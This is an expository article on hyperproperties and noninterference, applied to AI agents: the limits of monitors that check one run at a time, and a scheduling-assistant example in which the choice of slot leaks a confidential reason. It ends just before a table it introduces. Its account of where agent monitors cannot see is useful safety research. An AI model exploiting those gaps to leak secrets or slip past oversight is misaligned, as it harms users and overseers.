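# Hyperproperties and harms that no single execution trace reveals

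## Runs, traces and requirements that one run can break

A hyperproperty is a requirement on all of a computer system's possible runs taken together. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the concept in *Hyperproperties* (2009) because requirements are usually stated as tests that each run passes or fails by itself, and such tests leave out important parts of computer security, mainly confidentiality. Checking that the public output does not depend on the secret, for example, means knowing what the output would have been with a different secret, and a single run contains only one value of the secret.

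The same difficulty arises with AI agents, which are language models that use tools to read mail, change files, send messages and make payments. A common safeguard is a program or a second model that inspects each action, sometimes together with earlier actions, and allows or blocks it. This safeguard uses information from only one run. How much it can achieve depends on the kind of requirement, and computer scientists classified requirements long before anyone built such agents.

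### Traces, systems and trace properties

A trace is the complete record of one run, with its inputs, actions, tool results and outputs in order. Papers divide this record into different units. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses the successive states of a program, while *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, uses a finite sequence of tool calls. The choice of unit doesn't affect the theory as long as the trace contains everything the requirement mentions. Alpern and Schneider treat a run that ends as if its last state repeated forever, so that the same definitions cover both finite and infinite runs.

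A system is the set of all traces that a program or agent can produce. A program that reads one digit and prints "even" or "odd" has ten traces. An email agent has too many to write out, one for every combination of mailbox, request, tool results and random choices in the model's sampling. The system includes all of these possible runs, even though most will never happen.

Confidentiality requirements distinguish secret inputs, which an observer must not learn, from public inputs and outputs, which the observer may see. Much of the literature uses "high" for secret and "low" for public, and Clarkson and Schneider label every input and output event as one or the other. Who counts as the observer depends on the application. For an assistant that arranges meetings, the observers are the people who receive its messages.

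A trace property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks on its own. Formally it is a set P of traces, the acceptable ones, and a system T satisfies P when every trace of T belongs to P:

T ⊆ P

Clarkson and Schneider give the example "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file". If t[i] stands for the state at position i of trace t, the acceptable traces are

NRW = { t : there are no positions i < j such that t[i] is a file read and t[j] is a network write }

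If a system violates a trace property, it has at least one trace outside P, and that trace alone is enough to prove the violation. For example, if the property forbids network writes after file reads, an auditor needs only the log of one run in which that happens.

### Safety and liveness

Some trace properties forbid a bad event, and others require a good one. A safety property forbids a bad event that cannot be undone. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning such that every possible continuation of that beginning is also outside P. The rule about files and networks is a safety property because a trace that breaks it has such a beginning, ending at the network write, and nothing the program does later can reverse that write.

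A liveness property requires that something eventually happen. For example, guaranteed service requires that every request eventually receive a response. No finite beginning of a run can rule this out, because the response may still come however long a request has waited. Alpern and Schneider define liveness by this feature, calling P a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation in P. Adding a deadline turns guaranteed service into a safety property. If every request must receive a response within ten seconds, a request still open after ten seconds has violated the requirement, and nothing that happens later can change that.

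Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. One example is "the assistant only reads the calendar until it sends a proposal, and it does send one". The safety part forbids any other action before the proposal, and the liveness part requires the assistant to send the proposal eventually. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property P can be written as S ∩ L, where S is a safety property and L is a liveness property.

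For the proof, let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every trace except those in S but not in P. The traces in both S and L are then exactly those in P. To show that L is a liveness property, suppose it is not. Then some finite beginning b has no continuation in L, so every continuation of b is in S but not in P. Removing these continuations from S leaves a set that still contains P. It is also still a safety property, because every removed trace begins with b and no remaining trace does. But this set is smaller than S, which contradicts the choice of S as the smallest safety property containing P.

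The difference between safety and liveness matters much more to a mechanism that has to act during a run than to someone who reads the log afterward, because the complete log shows whether the response ever came.

### What a monitor can enforce

An execution monitor is a mechanism of that second sort. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) defines execution monitors as mechanisms that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to violate the policy. Firewalls and operating system security kernels are examples. By definition, a monitor has access only to the steps of the run so far. It cannot use future steps, other runs the program might have produced, or an analysis of the program's code, so a compiler that examines code before execution is not an execution monitor.

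Schneider used this definition to show that a monitor that can only watch a run and halt it can enforce only safety properties. First, the monitor's verdict depends only on the current run, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself, which makes it a trace property. Second, a policy that the monitor enforces exactly cannot have an acceptable run with an unacceptable beginning. Suppose an acceptable run passes through a stage at which stopping would be unacceptable, such as when a customer has paid and the seller has not yet delivered. Because the program might stop there, the monitor would have to prohibit that stage, which would also rule out the acceptable run. Third, a monitor that rejects a run must do so after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions mean that every unacceptable run has a finite beginning that fails the test and that no continuation can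 repair, which is the definition of a safety property.

Monitors of this class cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider pointed out that they cannot enforce the safety property "nobody waits for the resource longer than a fixed number of seconds", because time keeps passing after the monitor halts the program. If the policy counts execution steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before it exceeds the limit.

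The limit also does not apply to monitors with greater powers. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in 2005 that monitors able to also suppress actions or insert their own can enforce some properties that are not safety properties. One example is the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor holds each payment back until the program issues the confirmation and then lets both through, so a payment without a confirmation is never sent.

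This extra power is often unavailable for AI agents. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, analysed gates that decide on each tool call before it takes effect, and used the same payment policy to show their limit. A gate cannot retract a payment it has allowed if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment spoils runs in which the confirmation would have come. Ray proved that such gates can enforce only safety properties whose record-keeping fits in the gate's memory, even if every judgement about an individual action is correct.

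The first step of Schneider's argument still holds for monitors that can suppress and insert actions. Ligatti and colleagues state that a monitor deals with individual executions and so cannot enforce a policy that relates different executions to one another.

### A scheduling assistant

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what checks on one run can do and where they begin to fall short. A user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting next week and authorises it to share "my free/busy availability". The assistant may let other people learn whether each slot is free, but not why a slot is busy.

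The request is a public input and the calendar is a secret input, with a stated exception for whether each slot is free or busy. The assistant works in three steps, which Pandey and colleagues call collect, aggregate and report. Here are two of its traces.

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Find a time for a team meeting; free/busy availability may be shared | The same |
| Collect | Reads the calendar. One busy slot holds an ordinary meeting | Reads the calendar. The same busy slot holds a confidential interview |
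| Aggregate | Reduces the week to free and busy slots | The same slots are free and busy |
| Report | Offers slot 10 | Offers slot 11 |

Slots 10 and 11 are free in both traces. The calendars differ only in the reason for one busy slot, and the messages differ only in the slot offered.

The rule "never send the calendar to an outsider" is a safety property, and a reviewer can check trace A against it without opening trace B. The reviewer looks through trace A for a message that carries calendar entries to someone outside the organisation and finds none, so the trace complies. Trace B complies for the same reason. If the assistant had attached the whole calendar to a message for an outside address, that one trace would have proved the violation, and no later apology or deletion request would have changed the verdict.

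A single run can still break a requirement when the check has to remember earlier steps. Suppose the assistant copies the calendar into a file of notes and later mails the notes to an outsider. The last step looks harmless unless the checker has tracked what went into the file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation. In its main example, an agent uploads a status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive company inventory over the report, and then repeats the upload command character for character. The monitor allows the first upload, changes the file's label from public to sensitive when the inventory is copied over it, and denies the second upload because of the new label.

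Schneider represented such rules with his security automaton, a small machine that reads the run one step at a time and changes state in response. The rule "no message after a file read" needs two states. The automaton starts in a state that permits everything, and a file read moves it to a second state that has no transition for sending a message, so an attempt to send one ends the run. Some safety properties require memory that grows with the length of the run, though Schneider expected the policies of real systems to need only a modest amount.

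Monitors for AI agents apply the same idea to tool calls. *Agent-C*, the monitor in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace still complies. For instance, it can reject a request for data because the agent has not yet called the authentication tool. Ray considers an assistant with two rules. One caps the total it may transfer to any one recipient in a day, which requires a running sum for each recipient, and the other forbids it to send anything after the user revokes access. Each of these checks uses only the history of one run, though some need a long stretch of it.

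Applying such a rule can still be hard. The automaton for "no message after a file read" works only if its designer has identified every way the program can send a message, and Schneider warned that some of these may lie deep inside the program. Ray's assistant also has a rule against mailing personal information to unapproved recipients, which relies on a classifier that sometimes errs in deciding whether a paragraph contains personal information. A reviewer of the scheduling assistant might miss a calendar that the assistant had paraphrased. These are failures to recognise evidence that is in the trace, and a better reader would find it.

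Much of what users want from an agent has this form. Pandey and colleagues divide an agent's authorisation into five concerns and show that four of them, at least in their basic versions, are safety properties of single traces. The agent's actions must stay within the task. Its outputs must not come from forbidden sources. Its disclosures, including their total over the whole run, must stay within what the user consented to. It may use delegated authority only after a fresh check that the authority is still valid.

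The remaining requirement is that what the assistant discloses must depend only on information its purpose entitles it to use. Trace B offers a free slot to people who are entitled to know which slots are free, and the message does not mention an interview. Taken alone, trace A looks just as acceptable. Yet the free slots were the same in both traces, and the offer changed when the reason for a busy slot changed. Could any test find the fault in either trace alone, however much of the run it takes into account? Can every requirement on a system be checked one trace at a time?

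## Noninterference, and why no single run can break it

Noninterference is the clearest example of a requirement that no single run can break. It requires that changing only the secret inputs never changes the public outputs.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the idea for computers that people with different security clearances share. Cleared users do not interfere with uncleared ones if nothing the cleared users do affects what the uncleared users see. To test this, take any sequence w of commands that the machine might receive, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of cleared users. The machine must show an uncleared user u the same output after either sequence:

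out(u, w) = out(u, purge(w))

Suppose cleared users can create, change and delete a file F, which does not exist at the start. If these commands do not interfere with u, then u always receives the answer that F does not exist, even after somebody has created it.

### The two-run formula

Noninterference also has a form that compares two runs directly. Write in(t) for the public inputs of a trace t and out(t) for its public outputs. A system T satisfies noninterference if

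for all t, t′ in T: if in(t) = in(t′), then out(t) = out(t′)

The secret inputs don't appear in the formula, so they may differ between t and t′ in any way.

For the machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, the two forms are equivalent. These machines accept any sequence of commands, and the commands fully determine the output. Suppose that deleting the secret commands never changes the public output. Two runs with the same public commands become the same run once their secret commands are deleted, so their public outputs must agree. Conversely, deleting the secret commands from a run leaves its public commands unchanged, so the two-run formula requires the original and shortened runs to have the same public output.

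Here are four small programs that read a secret digit and send a public reply.

| Program | Reply if the secret is 7 | Reply if the secret is 3 | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prints 7 | 7 | 7 | Holds |
| Prints the secret | 7 | 3 | Fails |
| Always replies "OK" | OK | OK | Holds |
| Replies "OK" if the secret is 7, otherwise "Error" | OK | Error | Fails |

A program that leaks nothing and one that leaks everything can both produce the run with secret 7 and reply 7, so someone who sees only this run cannot tell which program produced it.

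### Why no trace property expresses it

The same is true of every possible run, and the proof depends on this. Suppose noninterference were a trace property P, meaning that a system satisfies noninterference exactly when all its traces belong to P.

1. Pick any trace t.
2. Build a system that accepts every secret input and every public input, and always gives the public reply found in t. When it receives the inputs of t, it also goes through the same internal steps as t, so t is one of its traces.
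3. This system satisfies noninterference, because its public reply never changes.
4. All its traces must therefore belong to P, including t.
5. Since t could have been any trace, P contains every trace.
6. Every system then satisfies P, including the program that prints the secret. But that program violates noninterference, so P does not express noninterference after all.

If t is a long exchange rather than a single reply, the constructed system plays back the public messages of t in order, whatever input it receives.

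The proof also shows that any trace property that all secure systems satisfy must contain every trace, so it cannot exclude any leaky system. But two runs are enough to prove that a system violates the two-run formula, so noninterference is an example of what Clarkson and Schneider call 2-safety.

Pandey and colleagues use a shorter proof for their rule about purpose. A system with only one trace always satisfies a two-run formula, because the trace can be compared only with itself. P must therefore contain every trace, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

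This shorter proof relies on systems with only one trace, which nobody builds, because a real assistant has to handle whatever calendar it finds. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a single-run check P that classifies every realistic system correctly, meaning every system that accepts all inputs. The longer proof does, because its constant-reply system accepts all inputs.

The longer proof also covers Goguen and Meseguer's original definition. Clarkson and Schneider formalise that definition as a requirement that, for every trace, the system contains another with the same public events and no secret inputs. A system whose only trace includes a secret input fails this requirement, so the short proof cannot use it as an example of a secure system. The constant-reply system meets the requirement because it contains such a counterpart for every trace.

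For agents that make random choices, Pandey and colleagues give an argument closer to the longer proof. For any single observation, they construct two agents that each produce it with positive probability, one whose disclosures are independent of the secret and one whose disclosures depend on it.

### Searching the output, and controlling access

Searching the public output for the secret is a simple way to look for leaks, but the table shows that it can both flag programs that don't leak and miss programs that do. The program that always prints 7 appears to leak the secret when the secret is 7. But it prints 7 for every other secret too, so an observer learns nothing about the secret from the output.

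*Security Models and Information Flow* by McLean describes a more realistic coincidence. To stop users from crashing a machine before it has logged what they wrote, the machine copies each value into a secret audit file and only then writes it to the public file. The information flows from the uncleared user into the secret file, although it can look like a leak because every public value appears in the secret file first. McLean uses the example to show that a statistical dependence between secret and public data does not prove a leak unless the secret data also influenced the public data. The machine satisfies the two-run formula because no secret input affects the public file.

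The opposite error is to miss the fourth program in the table. Its reply "OK" looks harmless because it contains no digit, but it reveals to the observer that the secret is 7, and "Error" reveals that it is not. Similarly, Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even a failed log-in reveals that the attempted password is wrong. Replacing "Error" with silence would not help, because an observer who expects a reply can notice that none came.

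Noninterference also differs from access control, which checks whether the requester of an operation has the right to perform it. Clarkson and Schneider express access control as a trace property, since each operation in a run can be checked against the requester's rights. The scheduling assistant has the right to read the calendar and send a proposal, so it can leak the reason for a busy slot without exceeding its rights. Conversely, a program that opens a forbidden file and discards the contents violates access control but satisfies noninterference.

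Access control can also protect secrets that noninterference leaves exposed. The original definition of noninterference covers only secrets that enter the system as inputs. McLean gives the example of a program that turns a public seed into a secret cryptographic key. If the program also prints the key on a public channel, it still satisfies noninterference, because it has no secret input. McLean reports that the developers of a system called LOCK added a separate access control model for such secrets.

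### Systems that make random choices

The two-run formula also works poorly for systems that behave randomly, as most AI agents do. If an assistant picks at random among equally good slots, two runs with the same request and the same calendar can produce different proposals. The formula counts this as a violation, although the difference does not depend on any secret.

For a system of this sort, the formula expresses observational determinism, which requires the system to look deterministic to the observer. Finkbeiner (2023), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, defines it as requiring that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output at every step. Clarkson and Schneider note that a well-known version by Zdancewic and Myers compares two runs only until one of them stops, so a program can still leak information by whether it terminates.

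McCullough's generalized noninterference allows random choices as long as the secret does not limit them:

for all t₁, t₂ in T there is a t₃ in T with the secret inputs of t₁ and the public inputs and outputs of t₂

Here t₂ stands for what the observer saw and t₁ for another secret the system might have held. The formula requires that the observer could have seen the same thing with that other secret, so the observer can never rule out any secret.

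*Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (Macedo and Pacheco, 2025) compares the two requirements on a model of conference reviewing. The observer is a reviewer, who may know the reviews and decisions only for the articles assigned to her. Macedo and Pacheco used an automatic checker to test three kinds of editor, with up to three reviewers and three articles.

- One editor always takes the most favourable recommendation among an article's reviews. Both requirements hold.
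- Another picks arbitrarily among the recommendations for the article. The checker found two runs with the same reviews, one recommending acceptance and the other major revision, in which the editor decided differently. The two-run formula fails, but generalized noninterference holds.
- The last picks among the recommendations for all articles, including those the observer may not know about. Both requirements fail, because the decision can now depend on secret reviews.

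Generalized noninterference cannot be checked one run at a time either. The constant-reply system gives the same reply for every combination of secret and public inputs, so it satisfies this property too, and the proof applies unchanged.

Generalized noninterference is weak because it considers only which outputs are possible. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Both outputs are possible for either value of the bit, so the requirement holds. But if the system chooses each option a third of the time, an observer who guesses that the secret bit equals the output will be right two times out of three. Worse, a programmer could implement this design by always outputting the secret bit. The design allows every run of that program, yet the program discloses the secret every time. A trace property cannot break in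 this way, because every trace of a system that satisfies it is acceptable, and removing some traces doesn't change the rest.

For an agent that samples its replies, noninterference should require that the secret not change the probability of any public output. Pandey and colleagues use this version for AI agents. It forbids the biased output in Clarkson and Schneider's example but permits a fair random choice between free slots.

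### Secrets that a program encrypts

Suppose a program encrypts a secret message with a secret key and sends the result over a public network. A different message produces a different ciphertext, so the program violates the two-run formula. Yet if the encryption is strong, an observer without the key learns nothing useful. The formula does not account for how hard it is to extract a secret from an output, and encryption protects a message only from observers who cannot do the computation needed to extract it.

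Askarov, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2008), in *Cryptographically-Masked Flows*, looked for a version of noninterference that permits encryption without permitting real leaks. Treating all ciphertexts as equal when comparing two runs would permit encryption, but it would also miss some leaks, as they show with a short program. The program encrypts a value and sends the ciphertext. It then sends a second ciphertext, which is a new encryption of the same value if a secret bit is 1 and a copy of the first ciphertext if the bit is 0. Good encryption schemes add fresh randomness each time, so the two ciphertexts normally differ in the first case and are identical in the second. An observer can read the secret bit by checking whether the messages match, without decrypting either.

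Askarov and colleagues instead treat encryption as a random choice among possible ciphertexts and compare what is possible under each secret, much as generalized noninterference does. They sort ciphertexts into more than one class, and every message can encrypt to a ciphertext in any of the classes. A program that sends a single encrypted message passes, because another message could have produced a ciphertext in the class the observer sees. The program with the repeated ciphertext fails, because two ciphertexts from different classes can occur only when the secret bit is 1.

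This result assumes, among other things about the cipher, that an observer cannot distinguish the ciphertexts of different messages. If the observer has the key, the encrypted message leaks as much as the plain one.

### Declassification

Encryption is one case of a broader objection, which is that strict noninterference forbids nearly every useful program that handles secrets. Sabelfeld and Sands list a program that publishes the average of a set of secret salaries, a service that reveals information after a customer pays for it, and a password check. Noninterference rejects all three because each has to produce an output that depends on a secret. It would also make the scheduling assistant useless, because if the whole calendar is secret, the assistant must make the same proposal whether the week is empty or full.

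The usual way to relax noninterference is declassification, a stated exception specifying which part of a secret a system may release. Goguen and Meseguer already allowed for exceptions in 1982 with conditional noninterference, which forbids one group of users from affecting another only when the earlier commands meet a stated condition. They mention declassification as one use for it.

To state what a system may release, let D(s) be the permitted part of a secret s. The two-run formula needs only one more condition:

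for all t, t′ in T: if in(t) = in(t′) and D(secret(t)) = D(secret(t′)), then out(t) = out(t′)

In other words, the output must reveal nothing further to an observer who already knows the permitted part, D(s). If D(s) is the parity of a number, a program that prints "even" or "odd" satisfies the formula, but one that prints the number does not, because 3 and 5 have the same parity and lead to different outputs. If D(s) is the same for every secret, the formula reduces to strict noninterference. If D(s) is the whole secret, the system may disclose everything.

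This reply answers the objection about useful programs, but the protection is now only as good as the exception. Sabelfeld and Sands explain that an exception may have to settle what the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. Settling only one of these may not be enough. They describe a shop that may record up to four digits of a customer's credit card number at each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, a few purchases reveal the whole number. Similarly, a password check that is allowed to reveal whether a guess is correct can reveal the password to someone who keeps guessing. The yes-or-no formula does not measure how much information leaks, so it cannot show how quickly such releases add up.

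An exception can also permit more than its author intended. If a policy allows a program to release a scrambled version of a secret, the formula compares only runs whose secrets have the same scrambled version. When the scrambling method gives each secret a different result, those runs always have the same secret, so even a program that sends the secret unscrambled satisfies the formula. Sabelfeld and Sands identify this problem in delimited release, a form of declassification in which programmers mark the expressions whose values a program may reveal. The definition ignores how hard a function is to reverse, so the problem can arise even from a natural-seeming choice, such as declaring the output of an encryption or hash function public.

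### The scheduling rule as noninterference

The rule for the scheduling assistant fits the same formula. The request is the public input, the calendar is the secret, and D(calendar) lists each slot as free or busy without giving reasons. Pandey and colleagues also use a function α that keeps only the parts of a message that matter to the policy: which slots the assistant offers, any reason it gives, how much detail it includes and who receives the message. Two proposals that differ only in their greeting therefore count as the same. The rule is

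for all t, t′ in T: if request(t) = request(t′) and D(calendar(t)) = D(calendar(t′)), then α(message(t)) = α(message(t′))

Traces A and B have the same request and the same free and busy slots. The assistant offers slot 10 in one and slot 11 in the other, so an assistant that can produce both traces breaks the rule.

Neither trace alone violates noninterference, even if the assistant must also obey an ordinary safety property such as "never offer a busy slot". An assistant could offer slot 10 whenever the week has trace A's pattern of free and busy slots, and otherwise offer the earliest free slot or report that there is none. It would handle any calendar, never offer a busy slot, and use only the information it may disclose. Trace A would be one of its runs. A second assistant could do the same with slot 11 and produce trace B. A test that rejected either trace would therefore reject a run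 of an assistant that does nothing wrong.

This argument requires that the policy leave the assistant some choice. If the free and busy slots determined every acceptable message, as they would if the assistant had to offer the earliest free slot, a reviewer could check each run against that instruction. Pandey and colleagues prove that their rule is a trace property only when α never differs between runs with the same request and the same D, a trivial case in which every system satisfies the rule.

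They also acknowledge that choosing D and α for a realistic task can take considerable human judgement. A user who shares "my availability" may or may not mean to reveal that some appointments are easier to move than others. If the user does, D must also distinguish movable appointments from fixed ones. A fixed confidential interview and a movable ordinary meeting would then give different values of D, and the difference between slot 10 and slot 11 would no longer be a violation.

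## Hyperproperties and how many runs a violation takes

A trace property divides traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Noninterference needs a different kind of division, because the same trace can belong to a secure system and to a leaky one. Clarkson and Schneider therefore divide systems. They define a hyperproperty H as the set of systems that a requirement allows. A system is a set of traces, so H is a set of sets of traces, and a system T satisfies H when it is a member of H:

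T ∈ H

A set of traces T satisfies a trace property P when T ⊆ P, which can be checked one trace at a time, but whether T belongs to a hyperproperty H can depend on which traces occur together.

Every trace property has a counterpart among the hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider call it the lift of P:

[P] = { T : T ⊆ P }

If a trace property P contains only two traces, a and b, its lift [P] contains the systems {a}, {b} and {a, b}. It also contains the empty set, which makes no difference because every system has at least one trace. A system satisfies P exactly when it belongs to [P], so the theory of hyperproperties includes the older theory of trace properties.

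Many hyperproperties are not lifts. Noninterference is one of them, since no trace property expresses it.

### Witnesses made of several traces

Suppose an observer can restart a system as often as she likes and record what happens each time. At any moment she has recorded a finite set M of finite traces. We write M ≤ T, where T is a set of traces, if every trace in M is the beginning of some trace in T. The recorded runs may continue, and T may contain traces she has not seen.

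A hyperproperty H is hypersafety if, for every system T outside H, there is a finite set M of finite traces such that

- M ≤ T, and
- every system T′ with M ≤ T′ is also outside H.

Once the observer has the witness M, she needs no more runs, because every system that could have produced these records violates H. H is a k-safety hyperproperty if every violation has a witness of at most k traces. Clarkson and Schneider show that the 1-safety hyperproperties are exactly the lifts of ordinary safety properties.

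| Requirement | Smallest witness that always suffices |
|---|---|
| Never delete the backup | One trace, ending with the deletion |
| Observational determinism | Two traces with the same public input and different public outputs |
| A comparison function is transitive | Three traces |
| An operation is associative | Four traces |
| The system never outputs all k shares of a secret | k traces, each with a different share |
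| Generalized noninterference | No finite set |
| The mean response time over all runs is at most one second | No finite set |

A program that sorts a list needs a comparison function, which takes two items and returns a positive number if the first ranks higher, a negative number if it ranks lower, and zero for a tie. The function must be transitive, meaning that if a ranks above b and b ranks above c, then a must rank above c. *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* (Sousa and Dillig, 2016) uses this requirement as an example of 3-safety. A violation takes three runs, in which comparing a with b and b with c gives positive numbers, but comparing a with c gives zero or a negative number.

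One example is a faulty function from Stack Overflow for comparing poker hands. If either hand is a full house (three cards of one rank and two of another), the function compares only the ranks of the three matching cards. If neither hand is a full house or four of a kind, it returns a tie. It therefore ranks three nines above a full house with three fives, and that full house above three twos, but reports a tie between three nines and three twos. Programs that use the function can crash or lose items from their collections.

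The need for three runs depends on the requirement as well as on the mistake. Someone who checks the function against the rules of poker, in which a full house beats three of a kind, can find the same mistake in the single run that compares three nines with the full house. The rules determine the right answer for each pair of hands, whereas transitivity allows any consistent ranking.

Showing that an operation is not associative takes four runs, because associativity compares two ways of grouping three inputs, such as (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), and each way uses the operation twice. Software that splits a calculation among many machines relies on associativity, since the machines may combine their partial results in any grouping.

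Clarkson and Schneider use secret sharing to show that k can be arbitrarily large. Secret sharing splits a secret into k shares, and someone who collects all of them can reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, breaking the rule "never output all k shares" takes k runs. If the system may split secrets into any number of shares, every violation still has a finite witness, but no fixed k is large enough for all of them. The requirement is then hypersafety but not k-safety for any k. An auditor who keeps only the last 100 logs would miss a secret leaked over 101 runs.

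### When the fault is a missing trace

A violation of generalized noninterference has no finite witness, because a system violates it by lacking a trace that combines the secret inputs of one run with the public inputs and outputs of another. Suppose that, in the logs for a certain request, the scheduling assistant always offers slot 10 when the busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when it holds an interview. If the assistant cannot produce the other two combinations, it violates the requirement. But the logs do not prove that it cannot, because later runs might include them, and a system that can produce all four combinations complies. Clarkson and Schneider explain that an observer of a black box can see which choices it permits but not which ones it rules out.

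This limit applies only to observers who cannot analyse the program. Macedo and Pacheco's checker could prove that one of their editors broke generalized noninterference because it had a complete model of the editor and could show that the required run did not exist.

Requirements of this kind belong to a class that Clarkson and Schneider call hyperliveness. A hyperproperty L is hyperliveness if, for every finite set M of finite traces, there is a system T with M ≤ T and T ∈ L. This means that a system satisfying L could have produced whatever the observer has recorded. Generalized noninterference meets this definition because adding the missing combinations to any set of records gives a set that satisfies it.

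The limit on mean response time over all runs is hyperliveness too. However slow the recorded runs are, the system might have another run with so many quick responses that the mean falls below one second. Slightly rewording the requirement can change its class. A limit on the mean within each run is a trace property, and a limit on the longest response time is a safety property, which a single slow response violates.

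Clarkson and Schneider note in the 2008 version of their paper that their formula for the mean treats all runs as equally likely. Real services produce some runs far more often than others. A large random sample of logs can therefore be strong evidence that the mean a customer experiences is too high, even though no finite set of logs proves it.

Some requirements belong to neither class. For example, a medical information system may have to keep patient records confidential and also notify patients whenever someone opens their records. With confidentiality understood as observational determinism, this combines a hypersafety requirement with a liveness requirement. Clarkson and Schneider prove that every hyperproperty H is the intersection of a hypersafety property S and a hyperliveness property L, much as Alpern and Schneider proved for trace properties:

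1. Let S contain every system T whose finite sets of records could all have come from systems in H. If T is outside S, it has a set of records that no system in H could produce, and this set is a witness. So S is hypersafety.
2. Let L contain every system in H and every system outside S. Take any finite set of records. If a system in H could have produced it, that system is in L. If not, every system that could have produced it is outside S and therefore in L. So L is hyperliveness.
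3. Every system in H belongs to both S and L. A system in both must be in H, because the only other members of L are outside S.

S is the part of the requirement whose violations we can detect from logs. For generalized noninterference, S contains every system, so we can never detect a violation from logs alone.

### Which noninterference is 2-safety?

Different versions of noninterference fall into different classes. Observational determinism is a 2-safety hyperproperty without further conditions, because two runs are enough to prove a violation, regardless of the system's other possible runs.

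In 2008, Clarkson and Schneider classified Goguen and Meseguer's original definition as 2-safety. Two runs with different public outputs proved a violation, one with secret commands and the other with the same public commands but no secret ones. The 2009 revision adds the condition that only deterministic machines are compared. The original definition was meant for such machines. If it ignores all other systems, it no longer applies to a leaky machine once random behaviour is added, so the two runs no longer prove a violation. An auditor can therefore treat the two runs as conclusive only if she already knows that the machine is deterministic. Otherwise the difference might be due to chance.

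Noninterference is harder to classify when some runs never end. A version that compares only the final results of runs that end is hypersafety, and a pair of runs is enough to show a violation. A stricter version also forbids one run to end while the other continues forever. Clarkson and Schneider show that this version is neither hypersafety nor hyperliveness. It isn't hypersafety because a run that is still going might later end with the same result as the other run. It isn't hyperliveness because two finished runs with different results violate it no matter what happens later.

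Probabilistic noninterference, the version suited to agents that sample their replies, compares the probabilities of public outputs. In the 2009 revision, it is hypersafety if the system has finitely many states, but this result depends on Clarkson and Schneider's choice to include the probability of each step in the trace. The witness consists of all the traces that together determine the probability of one public output under two different secrets, and there may be a great many of them. Ordinary agent logs record what the agent did but not the probability of each step, so two such logs with different replies do not prove a violation of probabilistic noninterference.

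### HyperLTL

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a standard language for requirements on a single run. Its operator G means "at every step from now on", and F means "now or at some later step". *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) extended LTL to several runs with a logic called HyperLTL, in which the variables π, π′ and π″ stand for traces. Each formula begins with quantifiers over these variables, ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists").

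Write in(π), out(π) and secret(π) for the public input, public output and secret input of trace π at the current step. Finkbeiner gives short formulas for two of the requirements above. Observational determinism is

∀π. ∀π′. in(π) = in(π′) → G ( out(π) = out(π′) )

Read aloud, this is "for every run π and every run π′, if the two have the same public input at the start, then they have the same public output at every step". Generalized noninterference adds a "there exists":

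∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G ( secret(π″) = secret(π) and in(π″) = in(π′) and out(π″) = out(π′) )

This means that for all runs π and π′, there is a run π″ that at every step has the secret input of π and the public input and output of π′.

The formula for observational determinism compares public inputs only at the start, which suits a program that receives a single request. In a longer exchange, new public inputs keep arriving, and once they differ between two runs, the outputs may differ too. Finkbeiner's formula for independence handles this case by requiring the outputs of two runs to agree up to and including the step where the permitted inputs first differ.

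HyperLTL can also express declassification. For a system that may reveal whether a password was correct, Clarkson and colleagues restrict observational determinism to pairs of runs in which the password check has the same result.

The formula often shows how large a witness must be. A requirement is k-safety if it starts with k "for all" quantifiers, has no "there exists", and continues with a condition whose violations all show within finitely many steps. "For every run, a response eventually comes" has a single "for all" but is not k-safety, because no finite record violates it. In the formula for generalized noninterference, the part after the quantifiers is an ordinary safety condition, because a single step at which the values differ violates it, but the "there exists" makes the whole formula hyperliveness. Finkbeiner therefore distinguishes safety of the part after the quantifiers from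 hypersafety.

The quantifiers also affect the memory needed for model checking, which means automatically checking a finite model of a system against a formula. According to Finkbeiner, the memory needed for a formula with only "for all" quantifiers grows with the logarithm of the number of states in the model. One switch from "for all" to "there exists" makes the growth polynomial in the number of states, and each further switch adds an exponential. But many requirements on information flow need only one switch, as Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann (2026) point out in *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties*.

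A designer who combines several requirements may also want to know whether any system could satisfy them all. An algorithm can decide this if the formulas use only "for all" quantifiers, but Finkbeiner reports that no algorithm can decide every case in which "there exists" follows "for all".

HyperLTL cannot express every hyperproperty. For example, it cannot express that there is a single deadline by which a certain event has happened in every run.

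### Removing behaviours can create a leak

Programmers often start from a design that leaves some choices open and then settle those choices one by one. Each step removes possible behaviours, so the finished program's traces are a subset of the design's. This process, called refinement, cannot break a trace property.

Refinement cannot break a hypersafety requirement. Suppose a design T satisfies the requirement but a program T′ ⊆ T does not. Then there is a witness M against T′. Every trace in M is the beginning of a trace of T′, which is also a trace of T, so M is a witness against T as well. This contradicts the assumption that T satisfies the requirement.

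Generalized noninterference lacks this protection, as Clarkson and Schneider's example of the secret bit showed. The same can happen with the scheduling assistant. Suppose the assistant is designed to toss a coin between slots 10 and 11, whatever the busy slot holds. The table compares this design with two programs that refine it, for a fixed request and a fixed pattern of free and busy slots.

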